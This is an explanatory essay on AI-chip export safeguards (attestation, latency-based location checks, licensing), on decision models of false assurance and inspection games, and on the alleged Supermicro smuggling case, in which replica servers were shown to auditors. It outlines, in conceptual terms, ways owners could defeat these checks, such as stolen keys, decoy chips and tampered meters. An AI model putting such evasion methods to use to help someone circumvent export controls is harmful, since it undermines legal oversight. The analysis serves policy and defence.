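# False assurance from broken AI chip safeguards

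## What AI chip safeguards report, and how a report can be false

AI chips are the specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, enforces the restriction. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, says that officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip once it has gone abroad. Chip safeguards, which many authors call "hardware-enabled mechanisms", could supply some of that information. They are features in or attached to an AI chip that report on its identity, location or use, or limit its use.

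Suppose an export official reads a report on 10,000 chips that a company in Malaysia bought with US permission. Every chip has replied to a server in the region with a valid signature, and quickly enough to indicate that it was in Malaysia. The chips are actually in another country, but the official sees no reason to send anyone to check. The example is hypothetical, but the quantity is realistic, because a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* put smuggled shipments at anything from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The official has false assurance, meaning confidence in a safeguard that is higher than its true condition warrants and that changes what the official does.

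### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, software or settings, which a distant party can check. It depends on a pair of linked numbers, a private key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone may know. The private key produces signatures. The public key is enough to check a signature but not to make one. On a data-centre GPU the procedure runs roughly like this:

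1. The maker builds a unique private key into the chip and issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to a genuine product.
2. The checker sends the chip a challenge containing a random number that nobody has used before (a nonce).
3. The chip computes a short digital summary of its firmware and settings, and signs the summary together with the nonce.
4. The checker tests the signature against the certificate, makes sure that the maker has not withdrawn the certificate, and compares the summary with the values that the maker has published for authentic hardware and software.

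The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old answer. If the challenge never changed, an owner could record one genuine answer, move the chip and replay the recording. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) explain this risk for their own scheme, which identifies a GPU by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. They add that challenges must be unpredictable, or the owner could prepare the answers in advance.

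The person who acts on an attestation result may never see the evidence behind it. *RFC 9334*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes an attester (here the chip) that produces evidence, a verifier that appraises it, and a relying party that acts on the verifier's result. For Nvidia's GPUs, the verifier is usually Nvidia. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes a cloud service that performs the final check and returns a signed result. Intel also offers an attestation service, but it forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia's service and returns Nvidia's result, so Intel's customers still depend on Nvidia to verify the GPU.

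Even a flawless GPU attestation result requires trust in the vendor's keys and gives no information about where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out.

### Location verification

Location verification estimates where a chip is, usually from how long the chip takes to answer a server, called a landmark, at a known place. GPS would be more exact, but its signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

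The landmark method uses the speed of light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Say that a landmark sends a challenge and the signed reply arrives t milliseconds later. In that time the signal has gone out and come back, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t kilometres.

A round trip of 1 ms puts the chip at most about 100 km from the landmark. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the equivalent one-way limit of 200 km per millisecond. Singapore is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would need a reply in under 3 ms to rule Singapore out.

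The formula gives only a maximum distance. The chip may be much closer, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. In an example from IAPS, a packet from Moscow to a server in New York travels 11,050 km through several European cities, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. Timing on that route could show only that the server was within 11,050 km of Moscow, an area covering more than half of the Earth's surface. Using more landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Still, a slow reply does not show whether the chip is in a permitted location.

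O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that when a measurement cannot rule out a forbidden country, regulators assume the chip is there. AI Frontiers adds that an owner who deliberately slowed the replies would probably produce a suspiciously wide area. O'Gara and colleagues worry more about replies that arrive faster than the regulator thought possible, because they make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is. A cautious regulator could base the calculation on the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The circle for a 1 ms round trip then grows to a radius of 150 km. From some trial measurements, IAPS guessed that this rule would often fail to clear chips that really were nearby, perhaps more than half the time.

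Location checks that time a chip's reply assume that the right chip sent it. Tee and Happel warn that an owner could move the real chip and leave a decoy behind to respond. The timing would then accurately reflect the decoy's location instead of the real chip's. Location checks need attestation to rule this out, so any flaw in the attestation also weakens them.

### Licensing

Offline licensing makes a chip's operation depend on a permission that runs out. In the designs that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the licence is a digital file, signed by its provider, that lets one chip do a set amount of work. A meter in the chip counts the work, for instance in clock cycles. When the count reaches the limit, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets a new licence. The chip stores the provider's public key so it can reject counterfeits. Each licence also carries a running number, so the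 owner cannot reuse an old one, and the identity of its chip, so it will not work on any other. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock extra functions of its processors.

A licensed chip need not report anything. If a stolen chip's licence ran out in March and was not renewed, for example, the provider concludes that the chip cannot be doing much work in June. That conclusion is wrong if the owner has tampered with the meter or the slowdown, and the provider has no report that could raise suspicion. Location verification does not require a way to slow or shut down the chip, though a government could combine the two and have chips shut down when nobody can confirm where they are.

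### Four conditions of a safeguard

Whether the official with the 10,000 chips should believe the report depends on the condition of the safeguard behind it.

| Condition | State of the safeguard | What the official reads |
|---|---|---|
| Working | It measures correctly, and the violation falls within what it measures | A valid report if the chips are in Malaysia; missing, late or failed replies if they are not |
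| Openly broken | It fails, and the official knows | Error messages, or a public warning that the results are worthless |
| Secretly broken | An evader can defeat it, and the official does not know | A valid report, wherever the chips are |
| Working but bypassed | It measures correctly, but the violation falls outside what it measures | A true report about something else, or no report yet |

Visible failures are a nuisance, but they prompt people to investigate. In one advisory, Nvidia warned that some of its GPUs could fail attestation after a legitimate repair. The repair permanently switches off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements, and older driver software did not recognise the change. Users saw error messages about mismatched measurements although the chips were sound, but nobody could mistake those errors for a pass.

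Bypassing a safeguard is harder to notice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that delay-based checks work only once someone has installed the chips and connected them to a network. If smugglers divert a shipment on its way to the data centre, the official gets no replies and may assume the chips are still in a warehouse. The chips may also stay in Malaysia while a customer in a restricted country rents their computing power over the internet, in which case every location report is true. Human inspections have the same weakness, because the chips can be moved after an accurate inspection. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

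These cases call for a second check that covers the gap, such as shipping records or a later visit, because a better-protected key would not have helped in any of them. A secret break is different because it also undermines the reports the official has already filed.

### Why a forged report looks like a true one

A signature check uses the signed message (which includes the nonce), the signature and the public key. It passes if the matching private key produced the signature, regardless of who held that key or where. An evader who has obtained the private key can therefore run the same signing procedure as the chip and produce signatures that pass.

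A report forged with a valid, stolen key looks the same to its reader as a genuine one. The fields listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include an overall result (true or false), the nonce, and the expiry date and revocation status of certificates. The forger can satisfy all of them. The revocation status helps only after someone has discovered the theft and the maker has revoked the certificate.

A valid report is about as likely when an evader has the key as when only the chip has it. The official therefore can't use another valid report to determine whether an evader has the key, and if the same flaw affects every chip of a model, 10,000 valid reports don't help either. Evidence that could distinguish the two cases has to come from elsewhere, such as an inspector at the racks or a safeguard that works on another principle. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes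 about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. After a secret break, the official still trusts a system that is no longer trustworthy.

### Who relies on the reports

Export officials use the reports to decide where to look. IAPS expects regulators to concentrate investigators on chips with suspicious results, and Avellar and Grunewald propose checking chips' locations continuously and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. This is sensible for an agency as short of money as BIS, but it also means that inspectors stay away from chips with clean reports. Reports may also influence what companies can sell. IAPS argues that better tracking would reduce the need for bans on whole countries, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location verification on exported chips. But O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely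 high confidence before rolling back existing controls.

Whether states agree to a treaty at all could depend on these reports. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but neither dares to go first. A state that can check its rival's computing can risk limiting its own, and it will keep to those limits for as long as it believes the reports. Harack and colleagues regard every verification tool as imperfect and want states to combine several.

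Chipmakers have commercial and legal uses for the same information. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought gaming GPUs in bulk for AI training, in violation of Nvidia's terms of service. A company could detect this if it knew how its products were running. US rules also require exporters to follow up on "red flags" that suggest diversion, according to Avellar and Grunewald. A seller has less reason to investigate when a chip's location report shows nothing wrong.

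Cloud customers use attestation to decide whether to trust a machine with secrets. In examples from Birkholz and colleagues, a server releases an AI model or a set of health records only to a machine that has passed attestation. If the result was false, the customer cannot take the data back.

### The owner as attacker

An export safeguard has to work against the owner of the chips, whereas most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. The safeguard is meant to reveal the conduct of the company that bought the chips, and that company keeps them in its own building, controls the network around them and can open them up. O'Gara and colleagues therefore require that, in timing-based location checks, the owner cannot read the private key in its own chip.

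CNAS notes that companies do not typically design commercial safeguards to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Tee and Happel, citing an Nvidia white paper, report the same limit for Nvidia's Confidential Computing, the set of features that provides the keys for current location schemes.

How much this matters depends on the owner. IAPS sorts adversaries by how much they will spend on attacks and how much they fear discovery. Minimally adversarial owners, such as US technology companies, spend little and strongly want to avoid exposure. Covertly adversarial owners, such as international shell companies, will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial owners, such as rogue states, spend heavily and do not mind discovery. Covertly adversarial owners benefit most from breaking a safeguard secretly, because a visible failure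 would bring the inspectors they hope to avoid.

Outsiders have trouble judging how well a given chip would resist attack. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together from scattered sources how Nvidia's system works, and cites the lack of public specifications as one of the main obstacles. An owner with thousands of the chips and a strong motive to study them may well find a weakness before the official who depends on them learns of it.

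## When a secretly broken safeguard is worse than none

An official who cannot rule out a hidden weakness in a chip safeguard still has to decide whether to act on its reports, for example by approving a sale without the usual site visit or sending the inspectors elsewhere. If she does not act on them, a broken safeguard wastes the money spent on it but does little other damage. Because the harm comes from her decision, a small model of that decision is enough to show when a safeguard is worse than none. The numbers in the model and in the worked examples after it are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real chips.

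### The break-even line

Suppose the official can either rely on the safeguard or carry on as she did before it existed. Carrying on has a value of 0. If she relies on the safeguard, she gains B if it is sound and loses L if it is secretly broken. Both are measured relative to carrying on, so L counts only the extra damage that relying on the safeguard causes, such as chip diversions that her old routine would have stopped.

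B could be large. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies in the chip supply chain could earn more if governments checked how exported chips were used instead of banning sales to whole countries. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a third country through which smugglers send chips to China. Reliable location reports might let companies keep selling there when the US government would otherwise extend its controls to that country.

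Write q for the chance that the safeguard has an undetected break. The expected result of relying on it is

(1 − q) × B − q × L,

which is the same as B − q × (B + L). Relying therefore beats carrying on as before only if

q < B / (B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 9, the line is at 10%. It rises to 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, and falls to 1% if the harm is 99 times as large. O'Gara and colleagues' view that governments might need extremely high confidence before they roll back export controls makes sense under this formula, because nobody can recall chips that have reached a rival's laboratory.

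Suppose the official believes the chance of a break is 2%. With B = 1 and L = 9, she expects 0.98 − 0.18 = +0.8, so she relies on the safeguard. If the true chance, meaning the share of comparable safeguards that are broken, is 20%, the expected result is 0.80 − 1.80 = −1.0. Over 100 such safeguards, she would gain 1 from each of the 80 sound ones and lose 9 from each of the 20 broken ones, for a total of −100.

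Being wrong about the chance is not enough to cause harm. The error has to carry the official across the line.

| Believed chance of a break | True chance | What she does | Result she imagines | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | Relies | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 2% | 20% | Relies | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| 15% | 5% | Does not rely | 0 | 0, though relying would have brought +0.5 |
| 25% | 20% | Does not rely | 0 | 0 |

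In the first row, she is far too confident but still better off than she would be without the safeguard. The safeguard is worse than none only in the second row, where the believed chance is below the line and the true chance is above it. Finding a better estimate than 2% is a separate, harder problem.

### Why free information should not hurt

Decision theorists have good reason to doubt that the second row can happen to a sensible person, because she can ignore the reports. If she correctly estimates a 20% chance of a break, she does not rely on the safeguard and ends up with 0, the same as if nobody had built it. If she correctly estimates 5%, she relies on it and expects +0.5. Her expected result is the larger of 0 and B − q × (B + L), so it is never negative.

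The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. According to the summary in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023), a person who revises her beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises her expected benefit does at least as well with the more informative of two sources, whatever she has to decide. Here, one source is more informative than another if someone could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first. Inspections plus attestation reports are more informative than the same inspections alone, because discarding the reports leaves only the inspections.

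The theorem is sound, but it applies only to an official who judges the chances accurately, keeps all her old evidence, and chooses freely each time, and only if nobody else changes their conduct because of what she knows. Export control and arms control seldom meet all these conditions.

### Overconfidence

Whitmeyer shows how badly things can go for someone who reads too much into a signal. In one of his examples, adapted here to safeguards, an official gains 20 by relying on a sound safeguard and loses 30 by relying on a broken one, so she should rely on it only if she is at least 60% sure that it is sound. She starts at 50%. A favourable test result should raise her to about 56%, but she overreacts, goes to 62.5%, and relies on the safeguard. Her expected loss is about 1.9, whereas without the test she would not have relied on it and would have lost nothing.

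A valid attestation report looks the same whether or not someone has stolen the chip's key, so an official can easily mistake it for evidence that the key is safe. If she grows a little more confident with every clean report, her unjustified confidence will have grown 10,000 times after 10,000 reports.

Trusting evidence too little is less harmful than trusting it too much. Whitmeyer, drawing on earlier work, notes that people who move their beliefs only part of the way towards the correct value are never worse off with some information than with none. For people who overreact, there is always some decision in which the losses have no upper limit. But Whitmeyer also constructs a case in which someone who underreacts does worse with a more detailed signal than with a cruder one.

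An opponent can exploit an official's misplaced trust in a safeguard. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) proves that if someone overreacts to a signal, an opponent can construct a choice in which they take an option that the evidence never justified. A smuggler cannot change the official's options, but he can pick the shipments and countries where her misplaced trust helps him most.

### Displaced checks

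Attestation can also do harm by pushing out something that worked. Suppose inspections catch 60% of diversions. Attestation arrives, and the agency cuts its inspections until they catch only 20%. If attestation works, it catches 95% of diversions by itself and the remaining inspectors find a fifth of the rest, so the pair catches 96%. If attestation is secretly broken, the inspectors are on their own and the pair catches 20%. (This assumes that inspectors are no worse at finding the diversions that attestation misses.)

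| | Attestation works | Attestation is secretly broken |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone | 60% | 60% |
| Attestation added, inspections cut | 96% | 20% |
| Attestation added, inspections kept | 98% | 60% |

If q is the chance of a break, the average catch rate after the cut is (96 − 76q)%. This falls below the old 60% when q exceeds 36/76, or about 47%. The formula is the same as before, with a gain of 36 percentage points and a loss of 40.

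The bottom row shows why people are tempted to cut inspectors. While attestation works, keeping all of them raises the catch rate only from 96% to 98%, so an auditor would see an expensive team that finds almost nothing. The team adds 40 points only after attestation breaks, and if the break is secret, nobody knows to look for that benefit.

Blackwell's theorem does not cover this change because the agency has swapped one body of evidence for another, and no processing of attestation reports can recover what a cancelled site visit would have shown. A well-calibrated official who controlled the whole budget would still make the swap only when they expected it to do more good than harm. But often a legislature or a finance department decides on the cut, and the people who understand the safeguard have to accept it.

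The same happens when a law dictates how to act on a result. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) studied experiments whose results go to someone bound by a fixed rule. One of their examples is a legal obligation to respond to safety inspection results in a certain way. They point out that Blackwell's guarantee depends on someone choosing the best action afresh after every result.

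With B = 1 and L = 9 as before, the official should rely on a safeguard only if its estimated chance of being broken is below 10%. Suppose a law instead obliges her to accept any safeguard for which that estimate is below 30%. Her estimate starts at 40%, so she refuses and gets 0. Then a laboratory offers a test that sound safeguards always pass and broken ones fail half the time. The safeguard has an 80% chance of passing, and a pass lowers her estimate to 25%. The law then forces her to rely on it, for an expected result of 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5. Averaged over passes and failures, the test makes her worse off by 1.2. The test was accurate and she interpreted it correctly, but the law kept her from refusing at 25%, as she would have if free to choose.

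Iqbal and Rainforth prove exactly when this can happen for rules that depend only on the current estimate. The answer depends on the shape of the rule's expected loss, plotted as a curve over all possible beliefs. More information is always safe if the curve is concave, meaning it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Under the law in the example, the expected loss climbs to 2 as the estimate approaches 30% and then drops suddenly to 0, so the curve is not concave.

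Trust in a monitoring system can lead a state to take more risks, as well as to rely less on inspectors. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, confidence in satellites and other remote monitoring led the United States, by the late 1960s, to discuss arms control terms it would once have considered unthinkable. Heritage is a conservative think tank and was criticising the standards of that period, so its account is one side of an argument. Still, it is ordinary for a state that believes it can detect violations to sign agreements it would otherwise refuse, and it then loses more if it cannot detect them.

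AI chip safeguards may be most likely to displace checks that already exist. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence), and they think these could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect that evaders could get around the technical layers, which are built into the chips or attached to them, until research makes substantial progress. A government that cut the human layers to fund the technical ones would for now give up the more dependable half.

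### When the other side responds

Blackwell's decision maker might be a farmer using a weather forecast, who can get a better forecast without affecting the weather. A better inspection system, however, changes how smugglers behave. O'Neill (1991) calls ignoring this effect "myopic thinking" in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*. Arms control theorists study the problem with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes these as mathematical models of an inspector and an inspected party who may have an interest in breaking the rules and does so strategically.

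In a simple game of this kind, a smuggler gains 1 from an undetected diversion and loses 3 if inspectors catch him. He breaks even when his chance of getting caught is 25%, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. An inspector whose test detects half of all violations has to test half of the shipments to keep his chance of getting caught at 25%. If her test detects every violation, she only has to test a quarter of them. In a fuller analysis, *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) similarly found that states use verification technology less often the better it is, and listed this result among several "paradoxes of information".

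Testing less is sensible as long as the test is as good as the inspector thinks. Suppose smugglers secretly find a flaw that makes the test miss half of the violations in the shipments it checks. The inspector still tests a quarter of the shipments, so the chance of getting caught is 12.5%, and each diversion now brings the smuggler 0.875 − 0.375 = +0.5 on average. The damaged test is as good as the old one, but the inspector is worse off because she uses it half as often.

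More attempts also lower the threshold in the displacement example. Suppose smugglers try ten diversions a year. With inspections alone, four get through. With working attestation and fewer inspections, an average of 0.4 get through. But if smugglers have a secret break, they have every reason to try more often, perhaps 30 times, and 24 get through. On these numbers, replacing some inspections with attestation does harm once the probability of a break exceeds about 15%, compared with 47% if smugglers still try only ten times.

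Trust in a safeguard can also lead officials to discount other evidence. In one of O'Neill's numerical examples, a better detector lowers the chance of cheating from 53% to 12%. Because the inspecting government knows this, an alarm from the better detector makes it only 50% sure of a violation, compared with 63% for the worse one. O'Neill considers this doubt reasonable, since the better detector does deter cheating. But suppose an official receives an informant's tip that is five times as likely if chips have been diverted as if they have not. The tip would make her 85% sure of a diversion if she started from 53%, but only about 40% sure if she started from 12%. If the detector is secretly broken, anyone who knows this is no longer deterred, but the official still starts from 12% and so discounts the tip.

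A rise in cheating does not prove that a system has done harm. In another of O'Neill's examples, a detector's false alarm rate falls from 20% to 10% and its detection rate rises slightly, from 44% to 46%. Cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3% because the government becomes more careful about accusing and the other side expects that. Yet the government's expected benefit also rises from 0.133 to 0.154, since it makes far fewer false accusations. Both parties in this model know how good the detector is, but a secret break would take that knowledge away from one of them.

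Other people's responses can make information harmful even when it is true and nobody misreads it. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers a market in which people trade claims to future corn. For example, one farmer might harvest 200 sacks in a dry year and 80 in a wet one, while another harvests the reverse. If they agree beforehand to share equally, each is sure of 140. If somebody announces the weather before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so before the announcement each faces a gamble between 200 and 80. Hirshleifer concluded that cautious people in such a market would pay an outsider not to reveal the weather before they had traded. He added that this conclusion weakens when people can use the information to produce more, as farmers could by planting a different crop.

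Bargains over AI may depend on uncertainty in a similar way. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a pact to give warning, under which both sides keep developing AI, is most plausible while neither can be certain that a temporary lead will last. It also cautions that each extra measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. A safeguard that worked perfectly but revealed who was ahead, and by how much, could therefore remove the leader's reason to sign. Most chip safeguards would reveal much less, so this danger applies more to ambitious treaty verification than to location checks on exported chips.

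### Open and secret breaks

In O'Neill's model, the observing government's worst outcome is a violation that it never challenges. It would rather make an accusation, even a false one, although any accusation would end the agreement. A government that knows about a violation can respond to it.

Likewise, once the official knows a safeguard is broken, she stops relying on it and her payoff returns to 0, minus whatever the safeguard cost. In the displacement example, the agency can send its inspectors back out and catch 60% of diversions again, instead of the 20% it catches while the break is secret. This takes longer if the agency has dismissed the inspectors and must hire and train new ones. Publicizing the break also risks letting other chip owners copy the method before the maker can repair the fault.

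How often breaks are discovered matters about as much as how often they happen. If B = 1 and L = 9, relying on the safeguard with a true break chance of 20% has an expected result of −1.0 when every break stays hidden. If a share r of breaks is discovered before doing harm, the expected result is 0.8 − 1.8 × (1 − r), which is positive once r exceeds about 56%. A fairly fragile safeguard can therefore be worth relying on if its breaks are usually discovered in time, while a sturdier one may not be if its breaks always stay hidden. For example, with the same B and L, a safeguard with a true break chance of 12% would still have a negative expected result if all its breaks stayed hidden.

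This makes secrecy valuable to the evader. He only has to keep the official's estimate of the chance of a break under 10%, not convince her that the safeguard is perfect. States that have broken a system often go to great lengths to hide it for the same reason, and the victim's losses tend to grow the longer the break stays hidden.

### When a weak safeguard still helps

A safeguard can still be worth having even if it isn't hard to break. O'Neill proves that in his model, making cheating harder makes it less likely, whatever the quality of the detector. His example is an illicit nuclear test at sea. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion, and some commentators doubted that it was one because the ocean there was so rough. In O'Neill's model, the difficulty of testing in a rough ocean makes a test there less likely overall,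 even though a cheater might choose the place because nobody would expect a test there.

A weak chip safeguard can deter small smugglers without stopping large ones. Suppose a smuggler makes $10,000 on each chip, and defeating the location check costs $2 million for laboratory work plus $1,000 per chip for decoys. He now makes $9,000 per chip before paying for the laboratory work, so he must smuggle more than about 222 chips to make a profit. Someone who deals in dozens would give up. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would still make $88 million instead of $100 million, so he would carry on.

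The check deters fewer smugglers if the first group to defeat it sells its method. If a copy costs $50,000, a smuggler can profit from a shipment of just six chips. Even then, the check does no harm as long as the official assumes it is weak, keeps her estimated probability of a break above the threshold, and leaves the inspections in place. It would do harm if she saw small-time smugglers disappear, concluded that the check was working against everyone, and stopped inspecting the buyer with 10,000 chips.

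## Dummy servers shown to inspectors in the Supermicro case

Keeping human inspections helps only if the inspectors can tell whether the chips are there. US prosecutors allege that in 2025 people running a smuggling scheme presented fake AI servers, first in an audit by the manufacturer and then in a government inspection. The manufacturer, Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), is a Californian company that builds Nvidia's GPUs into servers for data centres. Prosecutors have not charged the company. As far as is publicly known, nobody in the case relied on a chip safeguard. The checks were of the older kind that attestation is supposed to improve on, so the case is useful for judging how much attestation would have helped.

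### The alleged scheme

Prosecutors in New York filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, and it became public two days later. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Sun has since pleaded guilty, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The evidence has not yet been tested at trial.

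According to the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three defendants directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The company, which prosecutors call only Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. It allegedly sent large numbers of them to China without a licence, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

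According to the indictment, as reported in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026), the shipments were rushed to beat new US export restrictions due on 13 May. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1 that they had to speed up before then. Company-1 had been Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, bringing in $99.7 million. The servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks were worth about five times that amount.

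Prosecutors allege that Supermicro's compliance staff reacted to the growth by putting holds on shipments and starting audits, and that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). A hold keeps servers from shipping, so if a passed audit helped to lift one, the audit did more harm than leaving the hold in place with no audit would have done.

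### The "friendly" auditor

The first audit began in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who Gerut reports was a Supermicro employee. According to the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, the aim was to avoid scrutiny of the data centres where the servers were supposed to be. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

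The allegations suggest that someone at Supermicro was asking where the customer could run so many machines. A friendly auditor could skip this question, but it was a good one because thousands of AI servers need buildings, electricity and cooling, which are much harder to fake than a crate.

"Friendly" might describe an accomplice, or just a colleague who was unlikely to be awkward. The auditor is not among the three people charged. But an audit can lose most of its value without any bribe if a manager whose sales depend on the customer gets to pick who inspects it. (Outside auditors have a related conflict when the company they audit chooses and pays them.)

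Suppose the compliance team thinks there is a 30% chance that a customer is diverting servers. A strict auditor would pass 95% of honest customers and 20% of diverters, so a pass should lower the team's estimate to about 8%. A friendly auditor would pass 95% of both, so a pass should leave the estimate at 30%. But if the team doesn't know how the friendly auditor got the job, it will lower its estimate to about 8% anyway. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an audit can create false assurance before anyone has looked at a server.

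### The audit of August 2025

Supermicro planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers had gone to China and that non-working replicas stood in warehouses Company-1 used. The Justice Department counts thousands of replicas across the whole scheme, while Gerut reports hundreds for this audit. Sun allegedly texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw was delighted and kept placing orders in the following days.

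An inspector in one of those warehouses could have seen boxes, labels and serial numbers, but Supermicro needed to know whether 2,107 working servers were still in Southeast Asia. Even the boxes may have received little scrutiny, because prosecutors allege that Supermicro's compliance worker was off site during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for.

The compliance team's view after the audit is not public, but the customer seems to have passed, judging by Sun's message and the new orders. If the allegations are true, Liaw and Sun learned from the audit that replicas were good enough to pass.

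### The Commerce Department's inspection

In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, a type of end-use check in which officials visit to see whether exported goods are in the place the buyer declared and are being used as declared. Prosecutors allege that some of the August replicas appeared again, with labels and serial numbers attached, and that Sun made false statements to the officer.

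It is less clear than in August whether the officer believed the replicas were real. The Justice Department describes them only as part of "an attempt to pass" the inspection, without giving its result. Prosecutors filed their indictment about three months later, so any false assurance at BIS cannot have lasted long. BIS may also have suspected Company-1 before it sent the officer, in which case the visit would have misled nobody and the attempted deception would have given prosecutors more evidence.

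Prosecutors did not say in their press release what first exposed the scheme. The evidence they describe includes messages sent through encrypted apps and surveillance video of people preparing the replicas. Neither depends on an inspector noticing that a server was fake.

There had also been a public warning in 2024, when Reuters reported that China had acquired banned Nvidia chips in servers from Supermicro and other makers, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis note in their Reuters article on the charges. Anyone at Supermicro who trusted the August count would have had a reason to give such reports less weight, at least for Company-1.

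### Labels and working chips

A serial number on a label identifies a server but does not authenticate it, because anyone who can read the number can copy it. The private key in a GPU is much harder to copy. An inspector could also use several tests that are harder to fake than a label but easier to fake than a private key.

| What the inspector does | Could a non-working replica pass? | What a pass leaves open |
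|---|---|---|
| Counts the boxes | Yes | Whether they contain servers |
| Compares serial numbers with sales records | Yes, if it carries the right label | Whether the label belongs to that machine |
| Switches the server on and times a large calculation | No | Whether it is one of the servers sold to this customer |
| Has the GPUs sign a fresh challenge, and matches their identities to sales records | No | Whether the server will still be there next week |

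Opening the boxes would have been a weaker test than it sounds, because the replicas were physical copies of the servers. Switching a machine on would have shown whether it was real, but AI servers draw a lot of power and need cooling, which makes this hard to do in a warehouse, and nobody would have run all 2,107 of them.

If every box held a replica, testing one server would have exposed the scheme, provided that the inspector chose it and not the customer. Finding a few replicas among many real servers takes a larger sample.

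### Would attestation have caught it?

Attestation can expose a replica with no working GPU, because the replica has no private key and cannot sign a challenge. It can also be done remotely, which removes the need for an auditor who travels at the customer's invitation and might spend the day away from the site. But attestation would have helped only if somebody had used it in a particular way.

Someone has to request a signed statement from a GPU, because the GPU does not send one to its maker automatically after a sale. Since Nvidia usually verifies the evidence from its own GPUs, Supermicro's auditors would have needed either Nvidia's help or their own equipment on site. They would also have needed a list matching each GPU's identity to its server. Without one, someone could have used a single genuine server to pass the checks for many.

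The location of the server that answers also matters. If Supermicro had sent its challenges over the internet, the real servers could have replied from China with valid signatures. All 2,107 might have passed, and the company would have been more confident than it was after counting boxes. To avoid this, the auditors would have had to time the replies, or stand in front of a chosen machine and watch that machine answer.

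The hardest part is deciding what it means when a server doesn't reply, since real servers that are still in their boxes can't reply either. Company-1 could have said that its data centre was late and that it would install all the servers in the autumn, and honest customers have such delays too.

Suppose that 5% of large customers divert their servers, and that diverted servers never reply. Suppose also that one honest customer in ten still has every server in boxes three months after delivery, which is roughly the time between the spring shipments and the August audit. If none of a customer's servers have replied by then, the chance that it diverted them rises from 5% to about 34%, which justifies a visit but not an accusation. If only one honest customer in a hundred is still silent after nine months, the chance rises to about 84%. A rule that GPUs must report by a set date would make silence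 much more informative, because without a date the customer can always ask for more time.

Finally, the warning has to reach someone who will act on it. Supermicro's compliance staff allegedly raised concerns and stopped shipments, but colleagues with an interest in the sales allegedly got the shipments moving again. If an attestation alarm had only led to another hold, those colleagues might have had it lifted too. A report sent straight to BIS would have been harder for a sales manager to override.

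Attestation would probably have exposed the August replicas if an auditor had picked a few machines and demanded signatures from them, but so would plugging those machines in and running computations on them for an hour. Attestation would have been most useful between visits, when it could have shown that servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars had never been switched on where the customer said they were.

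### The indictments in Taiwan

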